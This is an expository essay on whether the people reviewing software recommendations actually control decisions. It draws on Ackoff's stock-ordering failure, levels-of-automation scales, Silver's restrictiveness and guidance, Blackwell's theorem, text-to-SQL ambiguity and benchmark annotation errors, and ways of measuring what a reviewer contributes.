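# Human oversight of computer recommendations: when advice becomes a decision in practice

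## What decision support systems are, and who was meant to decide

A decision support system (DSS) is software that gives data, models or recommendations to a person whose job is to make the decision. A management information system (MIS), which is an older and simpler kind of software, collects an organisation's records and reports them to its managers. An MIS might produce a monthly table of sales by branch, while a DSS might rank loan applicants for a bank officer or warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly. Both are usually described as informing or advising a person, who then decides. For nearly as long as such software has existed, people have asked whether that person really controls the outcome.

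### The stock system that nobody questioned

In *Management Misinformation Systems*, the operations researcher Russell Ackoff (1967) described a company chairman who had asked him for help. One of the company's divisions had bought about $2,000,000 of equipment for a computerised production and inventory system. After about a year, the division wanted to replace it with newer machines at several times the price, and the chairman admitted that he couldn't judge the request.

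For each part, the system used a reorder point, the stock level at which to buy more, and a maximum stock level, the most the division wanted to hold. The computer tracked the stock, placed the orders itself and printed reports on what it had done. Ackoff asked for a list of about thirty parts and the old daily reports, and began to plot the stock of the first part over time. The stock never fell much below the maximum because the program was treating the maximum as the reorder point. If the maximum for a bolt was 500 and the reorder point was 100, the program would buy more as soon as the stock came down to 500, when a clerk would have waited until 100 were left.

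The system's designer said that Ackoff had found one of its few errors by luck. The same error then turned up in more than half of the parts on the list. Ackoff also looked at parts that workers only use together, such as matched nuts and bolts. For more than half of these pairs, the previous day's withdrawals differed by large amounts that nobody could explain. By the end of the day, he estimated that the system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual system it replaced, mostly in excess stock.

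That figure is best treated as a rough estimate, since it rests on what Ackoff called quick and dirty calculations and he didn't name the company. The reordering error is more certain, because anyone with the daily reports could have found it by hand. The managers were entitled to ask the questions Ackoff asked. He thought they didn't because they felt incompetent to do so, and that they would never have let a manual system get so far out of hand.

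He used the case to argue against the last of five assumptions that he saw behind most MIS designs. Designers also assumed that managers mainly lack relevant information, when most managers have far too much irrelevant information (he had seen a daily stock report of about six hundred pages). They assumed that managers need whatever information they ask for, but a manager who doesn't understand a process plays safe and asks for everything. At one oil company, for example, market researchers forecast the sales of service stations from about thirty-five variables, and a model that used only traffic flow predicted better. Designers assumed that a manager with the right information will decide well, although many problems offer too many possibilities to sort through by intuition. And they assumed that more communication between departments helps, although departments with conflicting targets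 can use what they learn about each other to make matters worse.

The fifth assumption is that a manager needs to know how to use the system but not how it works. Designers who believe this make the system as unobtrusive as they can and assure managers that they need to know nothing more. Ackoff thought that these designers usually succeed in keeping managers ignorant, which leaves managers unable to evaluate the system. Many are afraid even to try, he argued, for fear of showing their ignorance in public. Much of the control of the organisation then passes to the system's designers and operators, few of whom know how to manage. He recommended that no organisation install an MIS before training its managers to "evaluate and hence control it rather than be controlled by it".

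He also had a design in mind. One company divided its market into about two hundred areas. Its managers entered tentative decisions for each area, the computer forecast the results, and the managers revised their decisions until the forecast matched what they wanted. At the end of the month, the computer compared the forecast with what had happened, and if the gap was too large to be explained by chance, a research team looked for the reason. This gave the managers a regular way to find out that the model was wrong, which the managers of the stock system lacked.

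Fifty years later, Lyytinen and Grover (2017) reused Ackoff's title, *Management Misinformation Systems*, for an essay arguing that nobody can follow his rule any more, because company-wide software now contains far more business logic than any one manager's job covers. One of their examples is a system at Heathrow Airport that combines several models to make hundreds of real-time decisions about gates, refuelling and crews, and no manager could reconstruct how it arrives at them. They say managers can still assess the results, know in general terms what goes in, and ask hard questions about the assumptions.

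They are probably right about the complexity, but this differs from Ackoff less than it seems to. He too found the error without reading the program, by comparing what the system had done with what it was supposed to do. But some decisions never produce the results needed for such a comparison. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Which decisions stayed with people

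Ackoff's stock system placed the orders itself rather than advising anyone. Many people at the time would have called this the right arrangement for that kind of decision, and Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why most clearly in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*. They sorted decisions by how much of the work can be done by following a known procedure. A structured decision, such as which discount applies to a customer's order, is routine enough for someone to write down the whole procedure. An unstructured decision, such as whether to buy another company, has no such procedure and calls for judgement throughout. A semi-structured decision has a procedure for some parts but not others.

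A decision's level in the organisation was a poor guide to whether a computer could make it. Choosing an oil company's mix of tankers and pipelines is a strategic decision, yet Gorry and Scott Morton thought a simulation could largely settle it. Scheduling jobs on the machines in a workshop is everyday work, but no good automatic method for it existed.

Computers could take over structured decisions. For the rest, the stated aim was to support managers, partly because decisions whose procedure nobody could write down still needed a person's judgement. Gorry and Scott Morton also doubted that more data would help much. They thought managers mostly needed better ways to understand the information they already had, so the software should give them models to think with, which analysts and managers would build together.

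By the end of the decade these systems had their present name, and Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, distinguished making decisions from supporting them. His example of decision making was a large company with a fast-moving business, which might let a computer decide by fixed rules whether to extend credit to a customer. Decision support was for complex choices in which a person and a computer did better together than either did alone, and its purpose was to help managers and "not to focus on replacing them". He listed systems in use, from portfolio management to budget setting, but gave no measurements of decisions with and without them, so the claim that the two did better together was still closer to a design hope than a finding.

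One of his arguments for support systems is that, unlike software that replaces a person, they don't have to be complete, because the manager or clerk is still there to override them. This argument deserves more attention than he gave it, because it makes the person's presence a reason to accept less complete software. That is fine if the person notices the gaps, but if they don't, the organisation has an incomplete system and nothing to make up for what it lacks.

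Gorry and Scott Morton expected unstructured decisions to keep becoming structured as people understood them better. Their example was inventory reordering, which well-paid middle managers had once done with considerable skill. By 1971 a formula did better on average for standard items. The example is awkward because they had read and cited Ackoff, and a good reordering formula doesn't stop a program from applying it to the wrong number.

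Scott Morton illustrated decision support with chess. No chess program of his day could challenge a good player, so he proposed a computer that would help the player. It would draw on a store of great opening moves and play out the endgame by exhaustive search, but in the middle game it would only point out obvious moves and pitfalls and answer "what if" questions. In 1997, however, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Once a computer becomes better at a task than the person it advises, a person who overrides its advice is more likely to make the decision worse than better.

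Writers on decision support systems (DSS) soon disagreed about what the term covered. Ginzberg and Stohr (1982), in *Decision Support Systems*, found colleagues defining it by the pattern of use, by the software's components or by the way a team builds it. They objected that these definitions ignored the central issue, whether the system supports and improves decisions, and suspected that people avoided it because decision quality is hard to measure. They returned to something close to the original idea, that a DSS is for situations where full automation is "not possible or not desirable". "Not desirable" allows for an organisation that keeps a person in charge of a decision a computer could make, presumably because it wants someone to answer for the result or to consider unusual cases. Keeping a person in charge only makes sense if that person can change the outcome.

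### Finding, designing, choosing

Gorry and Scott Morton built on the work on problem solving of Herbert Simon, who divided a decision into three phases. Intelligence, in the military sense, means searching the surroundings for situations that call for a decision. Design means working out possible courses of action and analysing them. Choice means selecting one. A fully structured decision has a procedure for all three phases. In a simple stock system, for example, the need to buy is identified when stock falls to the reorder point, a formula gives the quantity, and the system accepts that quantity automatically.

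In a semi-structured decision, one or two of the phases need a person, but the scheme doesn't specify which. Gorry and Scott Morton imagined a case where finding the problem is the hard part, so a person searches with the computer's help and leaves design and choice to it. The reverse is just as possible. For example, software that monitors deliveries might flag a supplier that has started to run late and list three replacements with their prices and delivery times, and a purchasing manager then picks one.

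She has made the choice, in Simon's sense, and her name goes on the order, but the software identified the problem and listed the options. If the best replacement is a firm missing from the database, she won't choose it unless she looks beyond the list herself. If another supplier is doing worse and the software hasn't flagged it, she has no decision to make. Someone can make the whole choice and still have little influence on what happens. The extent of that influence depends partly on system restrictiveness, the degree to which a system limits its user to some of the possible ways of reaching a decision.

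In Simon's account, the phases don't run in a neat order, which makes this worse. Someone comparing options may realise that the problem was a different one and go back to look again. The purchasing manager might see three expensive replacements and wonder whether deliveries are late because her own company orders at short notice. Going back would be natural for someone who did all three phases, but someone who receives only the list has to leave the software to do it, usually with other work waiting.

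### Where advice ends and action begins

Engineers met the same problem in remotely controlled machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied undersea vehicles and proposed a scale of levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version of the scale in 2000. The right-hand column below is an addition to their version.

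| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
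| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Selects and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

The computer's role stops being advisory after level 5. One could argue that it stops after level 4, since at level 5 the computer already carries out the action, but for control it matters more what happens when the person does not respond. Level 6 is the first level at which the action goes ahead anyway, so an inattentive person no longer holds it up.

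Ackoff's stock system belongs at about level 7 because it ordered parts and then reported the orders each day to managers who didn't see what the reports implied.

The scale describes who has authority over the action, which can differ from who decides in practice. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every suggestion without reading it is officially at level 5 but close to level 7 in practice. The scale also doesn't help designers choose a level. Critics objected to this, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the scale in the original report was never meant as design guidance.

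Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each of these four stages can have its own level of automation, which describes office software much better than a single number does. The phrase "a human decides" describes only one of the stages. The purchasing manager's system is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, but it only produces a shortlist of options and leaves her to choose one and place the order.

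### The terms

A *recommendation* is any output that favours one choice, whether a score, a flag, a ranking, a default or a proposed action. For example, a route highlighted by a satellite navigation system is a recommendation, while a plain road map contains none. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the recommendation and has formal authority to accept or reject it. An *override* is a final choice by the reviewer that differs from the recommendation, as when the driver takes the coast road instead of the highlighted route. The term is neutral about whether the reviewer chose well, since the coast road may be clear or flooded.

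*Formal control* is the reviewer's official authority to overrule a recommendation. A shop assistant has it over the prices at the till if the shop's rules allow her to correct them. *Effective control* is the reviewer's practical ability to notice a wrong recommendation and change the outcome. The assistant has it only if she can tell that a price is wrong, perhaps because she put up the shelf label that morning, and if her correction changes the customer's bill. With a long queue and two thousand products, she may rarely be able to catch a wrong price, even though she has the authority to correct it.

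The gap between the two is familiar from industrial automation. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in those jobs supervised automated systems, so the comparison with office work is loose, but a reviewer who approves a long run of sound recommendations is in a similar position.

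*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, someone typing up a handwritten letter lets the spelling checker change an unusual surname, even though the correct spelling is on the desk. Experiments can test whether reviewers do this often, and under what conditions. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a commuter whose phone once sent her into a traffic jam goes back to her usual road for good, although the phone's route is quicker on most days.

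Overriding a computer's recommendation may not always improve the decision, though discussions of human oversight tend to worry only about automation bias. Lyytinen and Grover cite research on hiring in which a simple equation beat human intuition by a fair margin, and other work suggesting that managers do worse when they apply their judgement after the model has produced its answer than when they feed it in beforehand. With most decision support systems, reviewers apply their judgement afterwards.

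## How a system limits what its user can see, ask and choose

By the time a reviewer judges a recommendation, other people have already made many of the choices that affect the outcome. They decided which facts to store, what the screen would show and which buttons it would have. Mark Silver, an information systems researcher, developed a theory of how such choices affect users of decision support systems (DSS). Its two main concepts are restrictiveness and guidance.

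### Restricting and guiding

Silver (1988), in *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, pointed out that a decision support system takes some ways of deciding away from a manager who relies on it, as well as adding to what she can do. For example, a program that ranks job applicants by a weighted score supports only one method, which is to give each criterion a weight and add up the points. A manager can't use it to drop everyone without a driving licence and then read the remaining applicants' letters. She can still do that on paper, so the restriction applies only while she relies on the program.

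Silver asked people to use three systems and rank them from most to least restrictive. The rankings agreed to a significant degree but also differed substantially, so how restrictive a system feels depends partly on who is using it. The differences would make sense if some users never discovered many of the functions, since they would be limited to the ones they had found.

Guidance concerns the judgements that a system leaves open, such as what to do next or how to estimate next year's sales. Silver (1991) argued in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support* that a system may guide its users through these judgements deliberately or inadvertently. If the applicant-ranking program starts with every weight set to 10, many managers will probably leave most of them at 10, whether or not the programmer thought about the number. Parkes (2010) quotes Silver's view in *Designing Effective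 Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance* that a designer who decides against deliberate guidance has in effect accepted the inadvertent kind.

Deliberate guidance can be informative or suggestive. Parkes built a system that asked users a series of questions about an insolvent company to help them decide whether to close it or let it go on trading. One version gave informative guidance by defining the terms. Another gave suggestive guidance by proposing answers to some of the intermediate questions, such as whether the insolvency practitioner would get paid. The suggestions brought novices closer to the experts' answer in her test, but they also show that a system can steer its user well before it produces a final recommendation.

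A system can steer its user without suggesting anything. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, an experimental paper that builds on Silver, attributes the influence of DSS features to the effort each way of deciding takes. A spreadsheet lets a manager raise last year's budget by 3 per cent in a minute, while building a budget from nothing is still allowed but takes her a week.

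Restricting users is the surest way to make them all follow the same method, as when a bank wants every loan officer to apply the same affordability test. It also makes a system easier to learn. Guidance suits decisions where the standard method is usually right but the designer can't foresee every case. Both can fall short, though. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* reports an experiment in which a ban on small changes to sales forecasts also discouraged useful changes, and users often ignored guidance.

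How a designer uses restrictiveness and guidance depends on what the system is for. Researchers agreed that a decision support system changes how people and organisations decide, but disagreed about who sets the direction of the change. In a 1990 paper, Silver tried to accommodate both views by distinguishing directed from nondirected change. In directed change, the designer has a better way of deciding in mind and builds the system to move people towards it. In nondirected change, the designer gives people the means to find their own way. Silver used restrictiveness and guidance to describe four strategies for directed change and five for nondirected change.

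A hospital that wants its doctors to prescribe a cheaper antibiotic can remove the expensive one from the menu, which restricts them, or list the cheaper one first, which guides them. Both are forms of directed change. If the hospital wants doctors to examine their own prescribing habits and draw their own conclusions, it needs a system that has many functions and probably helps doctors find them, so nondirected change can also involve plenty of guidance.

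Directed change may well produce better prescriptions. It also means someone other than the doctor has made part of the decision, for every patient at once and usually months earlier. Silver's later chapter, *On the Design Features of Decision Support Systems* (2008), tells designers to keep asking what the decision maker will do with the system.

### From the stored record to the final click

A fact has to pass through several stages before it can affect a decision. First, somebody has to record it in a usable form. NHS Scotland's guidance for people who build decision-support tools, the Right Decision Service's *Aim for the "art of the possible"*, warns that tools connected to patient records depend on coded data, such as smoking history or drug allergies. If a doctor types "rash after penicillin" into the free-text notes, prescribing software that reads only the coded allergy field won't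 warn the next doctor.

Organisations also record substitutes for what they care about. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, gives the examples of predicted cost for need and a score for merit, and argues that these substitutes shape people's options before anyone makes a final decision. Ji's argument is philosophical and doesn't measure this effect, but the problem is easy to recognise. A caseworker who sees only predicted costs can't tell a family that needs little from one that has never managed to get help, because both may have low predicted costs.

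How long an organisation keeps its records also limits what a user can see. If a purchasing manager can see only twelve months of deliveries, a supplier whose deliveries collapsed during a strike three years ago looks the same to her as one that coped. There may be a good reason to delete old records, such as privacy or fairness to people with old debts, but she needs to know how far back the records go.

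Users may also lack permission to see the data behind a recommendation. For example, a benefits officer may receive a risk score based on tax records she is not allowed to open. If the score is high because another person's income was entered under the wrong number, she will see the score but not the error.

Even a user with full permission to see the data may have no way to ask the question they need answered. A *query constraint* is a limit on which questions a user can put to the stored data, how often, at what cost or how far back. For example, if a complaints system allows searches by customer name but not by product, staff can find out whether a customer has complained before but not whether a model of kettle has caught fire before, although the answer is in the same records. The cost of queries or a limit on their number can have the same effect, as with the British Post Office's audit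 queries on its branch accounts.

The answer then has to fit on a screen, so the software combines figures, ranks results and leaves some out. The way it combines figures can greatly change the result. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, cite an influential study that reported that high public debt slows economic growth. The study averaged growth within each country first and then across countries, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with many. With corrected data and equal weight for each year, growth in the high-debt countries was 2.2 per cent a year instead of −0.1 per cent. A finance minister who saw only the final average would have had no reason to suspect the data errors or the effect of the weighting.

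A simple cut-off can hide options that tie with the one shown. One question in BIRD, a widely used set of test questions about databases, asks for the cards in a certain set with the highest value on some measure. Twelve cards tie for first place, but the official answer shows only one. If a hiring system did the same with job applicants, the recruiter would see one of twelve equally ranked people, chosen by a tie-breaking rule the recruiter had never seen.

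Finally, the system limits what the reviewer can do. A claims handler's screen might offer "approve" and "refuse" but no way to ask the claimant for a receipt, so she has to choose one even when she is unsure. She will notice the missing option as soon as she wants it, unlike a fact that nobody recorded.

### When no record looks like no problem

A gap in the records does more harm when it looks like an answer. Suppose a patient has no entry in a hospital database's allergy table. A nurse may have asked and the patient has no allergies, nobody may have asked, or the allergy may be in the free-text notes. If the screen prints "Allergies: none" in all three cases, the software presents a missing entry as a fact about the patient. The fix is to store "asked, none reported" as a separate, dated entry and to print "not recorded" when there is no entry.

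A search can return nothing even when the record exists. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), an audit of database test questions, describes a request for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The official query searched for the name in lower case, but the database stored it with capitals, so the query returned an empty table. A school secretary would reasonably conclude that the school had no number for him.

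Blank fields can hide records in a subtler way. Most business databases are queried in SQL, a formal language in which a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false. A request for all customers whose country isn't France therefore leaves out every customer with no country on file. If someone asks for the customers who don't appear in a list of complaints, and one complaint has a blank customer number, one common way of writing the query returns no one, because the blank could stand for any customer. The result makes it look as if every customer has complained.

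### The claims that nobody flagged

All these limits affect what a reviewer can achieve even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. Its software flags 100 claims for review, including 40 of the fraudulent ones. The insurer pays the rest automatically, so the reviewer never sees the other 10 fraudulent claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
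|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A perfect reviewer of the 100 flagged claims stops the 40 frauds and clears the 60 false alarms. She overrides the software 60 times, so she would look independent if judged by how often she disagrees with it. She does control the outcome for those 60 claimants, but all her overrides change "suspicious" to "fine". The insurer still pays the 10 fraudulent claims that the software missed, and checking the flagged claims more carefully would not prevent this, because those 10 aren't among them.

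She could also look at some of the other 900. If she checks 90 at random, she finds 90 × 10/900 = 1 fraud on average, and about a third of the time she finds none. This nearly doubles her work for one more fraud. To find five on average, she would have to check 450.

Checking a sample of unflagged claims catches little fraud, but it helps the insurer estimate how much the software misses. The reviewer can't learn this from the flagged claims, however well she reviews them. One batch is not enough for a reliable estimate, since the sample could easily include no frauds or three. After ten batches, she has checked 900 unflagged claims and found about 10 frauds, which suggests that the software misses roughly 10 in every batch of 1,000.

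If the software gives every claim a score, a reviewer might find more of the frauds it missed by checking the claims just below the cut-off. That depends on whether she can see how claims below the cut-off are ranked, and whether the missed frauds scored close to it. A new kind of fraud that resembles an ordinary claim could rank at the very bottom.

### A missing date, and Blackwell's result

In the next example, the reviewer sees every case that matters. Software has marked 100 files as high risk, but 30 of the marks are wrong because they are based on an outdated record. The screen doesn't show the record's date or anything else that would distinguish those 30 files from the other 70.

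If the reviewer accepts all 100 marks, she is right 70 times. If she rejects *k* of them, she has to pick them blindly, so on average 70 per cent of her rejections are mistakes. Her expected number of correct decisions is 0.7 × (100 − *k*) + 0.3 × *k* = 70 − 0.4*k*. Each rejection lowers that number by 0.4, so her best policy is to accept everything.

That calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If wrongly accepting a mark does more than 7/3 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, she should reject all 100 instead. Either way, she has to treat every file in the pile the same way.

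The user had no evidence to check when she accepted all 100 marks, including 30 wrong ones. An auditor who saw that result would probably diagnose automation bias, but training the user to be more sceptical would only lower her score.

Now suppose the screen shows the date of each record, and 40 of the files have old records, including all 30 with wrong marks. If she accepts the 60 recent ones and rejects the 40 old ones, she is right 90 times instead of 70. If the 30 files with wrong marks were the only ones with old records, she could get all 100 right.

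*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that two signals can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. A designer might see no reason to display a record's date, for example, because it may not help a user judge risk on its own, even though it could help when combined with other information.

The screen without the date is a coarser version of the screen with it, and a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell covers all such cases. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses "experiment" for any source of information about an unknown state of the world. Suppose someone can produce a second source from a first by merging or randomly scrambling the first source's signals, without looking at the true state. Then any result attainable with the second source is also attainable with the first, whatever the decision and the consequences of error.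 This is because a person with the finer signal can do the merging or scrambling herself and then follow whatever rule worked for the coarser one, which can't be turned back into the finer signal.

Each source can be written as a table of probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each signal. If *μ* is the first source's table and *ν* is the second's, the second source is a scrambled version of the first when *ν* = *μQ*, where each row of *Q* gives the chances of turning one original signal into each of the new ones. Conversely, if one source is at least as good as the other for every possible decision, the other must be a scrambled version of it. Blackwell could prove this only for two possible states in 1951, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a fuller treatment.

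Blackwell's theorem implies that a coarser signal never permits better decisions, though it can permit equally good ones, depending on what the reviewer is allowed to do. The proportions in the table below come from an online QuantEcon lecture, *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*; the insurance setting is added here. One display sorts claims into green, amber and red. The other removes amber and assigns its claims at random to green or red.

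| Display | 100 sound claims | 100 fraudulent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 60 green, 30 amber, 10 red | 10 green, 30 amber, 60 red |
| Two colours | 75 green, 25 red | 25 green, 75 red |

If the reviewer can only pay or refuse a claim, adding an amber rating doesn't help her. With only green and red, she gets 150 of the 200 claims right by paying green and refusing red. With amber added, she still gets about 150 right: 120 of the green and red claims, and about 30 of the 60 amber claims, since she has an even chance of being right on each.

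Suppose she can now send 60 claims to an investigator who always finds the truth. If the screen shows three colours, she sends the amber claims and makes 20 mistakes on the rest. If it shows only two, she doesn't know which 60 to send, and she gets a quarter of the other 140 wrong, which makes 35 mistakes. So a limit on actions can make good information useless, and an "investigate" button is less useful if the screen hides which cases are doubtful.

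The theorem has two limits. It doesn't rank the many reports that aren't coarser or finer versions of each other, such as weekly sales for the whole company and monthly sales by branch. It also concerns what the best possible user could do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in the same way and notes that real people may misread advice or give it the wrong weight. Ackoff's manager with a six-hundred-page stock report had very fine information and would probably have done better with one page. Blackwell's result therefore doesn't mean that a system should show everything, but it does mean that a reviewer can't make up for a missing date by thinking harder.

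### What the reviewer knows and the system lacks

A reviewer can sometimes make up for what the system doesn't show her by using *private information*, meaning relevant facts that she has and the system lacks. If she visited one of the 100 families last week and knows that their record is out of date, she can confidently reject the system's mark on that family.

Software vendors sometimes acknowledge such gaps. EHRYourWay, which sells patient-record software, discloses that its AI suggestions don't draw on the full patient chart unless someone has included the history in the current visit's notes. A doctor who remembers the patient's heart operation may therefore know something crucial that the AI didn't use. The company also lists over-reliance as a known risk and requires a clinician to review any diagnosis, but this review is a safeguard only if the clinician remembers the history or has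 time to open the chart.

The best argument for having a person review the software's recommendation is that she may know something the software doesn't, which gives her a reason to disagree beyond mere doubt. How much reviewers know that the software doesn't has to be measured, and it is easy to overestimate. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which the computer's predictions carried about 65 per cent of the value that perfect use of all the information would have given. People's unaided decisions carried about 15 per cent. When people saw the predictions before deciding, their decisions carried about 30 per cent, less than half of what they could have achieved by copying the computer.

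People and the computer relied on different cues, so combining their judgments could have helped. But displaying the computer's predictions didn't get people to combine them well with their own. This was only one task, and the participants weren't judging patients they had known for years. A reviewer with private information could do much better if the system lets her use it.

### Asking a database in ordinary language

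One of the older limits on what users can ask has loosened considerably. A manager whose question wasn't on the menu used to need a colleague who could write SQL. Text-to-SQL software now translates her question from ordinary language into a query. Most early versions relied on templates and hand-written rules, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). Newer ones use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and can handle far more varied questions and databases.

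The manager can now ask almost anything, but she usually can't read the query, so she has to trust that it matches what she meant. *TAHOE* (2026) separates two kinds of query error. A syntax error breaks the rules of the language, so the database rejects the query. A semantic error is more serious because the query runs but returns the wrong data, and she may put the wrong number in a report.

Ordinary mistakes in a query can produce a wrong number. *SQLens* (2025) gives the example of a database with one table called "dept" and another called "department". A query may average the salaries in the wrong one. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* describes a query meant to find which professionals had carried out a treatment that cost less than average. The query didn't link each treatment to the professional who carried it out, so it returned fifteen names instead of five. That query was the test's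 official answer, so a faulty query needn't come from a language model.

In other cases the query is a fair reading of the question, but not the one the manager meant. Xu and colleagues use the example of the average rental price of films per day. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. But dividing the average price, $6, by the average rental period, four days, gives $1.50.

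The gap can be much larger. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The official answer is 2,260, because the query counts an account once for every matching transaction. Counting each account only once gives 55, which is surely the number most people asking "how many accounts" would want.

Xu and colleagues tested how often language models point out such a choice. They wrote 204 sets of three requests that differed only in whether they asked for the first reading, asked for the second, or did not specify one. They gave these requests to two models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna). They instructed the models to state any important assumption that the request left unsettled and to add queries for other readings.

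The models were right in 80 to 98 per cent of cases when the request was specific, but often returned only one reading when it was open. Even among the sets where a model could compute both readings, Sonnet returned both in 58 per cent, GPT-6 Sol in 48, Haiku in 31 and GPT-6 Luna in 15. In 38 to 70 per cent of all sets, the accompanying explanation mentioned that there was a choice. The models did worst on ties, where none gave both readings in more than one of the 22 sets.

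The researchers built these requests to be open to more than one reading, so the percentages don't show how often a manager's own questions would go wrong. About one in ten of BIRD's development questions has a different answer under another reading, which is a better clue. Among commercial products, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and offers alternatives, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if whoever set it up instructed it to. When these assistants do answer, they base the answer on one reading and describe it, which helps a manager who reads the description and realises there was another way to count.

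Xu and colleagues had the model first list the possible readings of a request and then answer each one separately. The share of open requests for which every reading was covered rose by 29 to 63 percentage points compared with giving a single answer. Silver would call this informative guidance, and it lets the manager make a choice she didn't know she had.

Overall accuracy is hard to judge from the published scores. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) puts leading systems at around 73 per cent on BIRD and above 90 per cent on Spider, an older and easier test. For Spider 2.0, which imitates company databases, it cites roughly 21 per cent, a figure that dates from the test's introduction and is a poor guide to current systems. The paper itself studies searches in Jira, a program for tracking work. Models got over 90 per cent right when the request closely followed the wording of the query language, but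 under 30 per cent when it was a paraphrase, which is how people who don't know the query language will mostly ask.

Models also seem to answer less accurately as databases grow. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses artificial company databases of increasing complexity. Among queries that ran, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the expected result 87.4 per cent of the time with 10 tables, 74.9 per cent with about 50 and 68.7 per cent with about 170. An older model, GPT-4o, fell from 79.8 to 57.2 per cent. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the data are synthetic, an earlier pilot with fewer questions showed accuracy rising with complexity, and newer models exist. But the databases include realistic difficulties, such as a column called "status" that means different things in different tables.

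The answer keys are a bigger problem. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had experts check a standard subset of BIRD and found errors in 52.8 per cent of the examples. In the version of Spider 2.0 that they examined, they found errors in 62.8 per cent of the 121 examples with public answers. The official query for one BIRD question about grades 1 to 12 returned a figure that included kindergarten. When the researchers corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent, moving it from seventh place to first.

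So the models are probably better at writing queries than their scores suggest. Xu and colleagues found the same thing using a different method. On BIRD questions they had held back, the four models answered 49 to 74 per cent correctly as worded, and 96 to 100 per cent when given an exact description of what the official query does. But a manager can't supply that description, because someone who could specify every join and tie-break would have little need for the software. Much of the missing information may also be specific to the company. The questions in *EntSQL* (2026), a test built from real company data, depend on private business rules and internal reporting conventions, which no model can work out from column names.

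A manager can still check the result against something she knows, much as Ackoff checked the stock system without reading its program. If she knows that her region has a few hundred accounts, she will see at once that 2,260 can't be right, but she will probably believe the figure if she asked because she had no idea.

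## How to measure who is deciding

A manager who accepts every figure her query software returns may have checked all of them against what she knows, or none of them, and her recorded decisions would look the same. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that merely including a person in a process is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. An organisation that relies on a reviewer therefore needs a way to find out what she contributes.

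The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, is the easiest figure to collect, but it means little without a separate measure of the system's accuracy. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99 per cent of the time, and someone who approves everything without looking agrees 100 per cent of the time. If the system were right only 60 per cent of the time, 99 per cent agreement would mean that reviewers were accepting nearly all of its errors.

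Even then, the same agreement rate can come with very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right in two-thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two-thirds. She is right every time if she rejects exactly the wrong third, but only a third of the time if all her rejections fall on good advice. Researchers still use the figure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that eight reported agreement rates. They point out that these rates don't show whether following the advice was right.

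### Corrections and spoiled answers

For a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong answer. To find how many final decisions are right, start with the number the system got right, add the errors the reviewer corrected and subtract the right answers she spoiled. Dividing by the number of cases gives

final accuracy = system accuracy + (errors corrected − right answers spoiled) / number of cases

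*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) splits decisions into right and wrong agreements and right and wrong overrides, and the formula follows from these definitions. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and two reviewers each override it 60 times.

| | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 30 | 30 | 90% |
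| Second reviewer | 50 | 10 | 94% |

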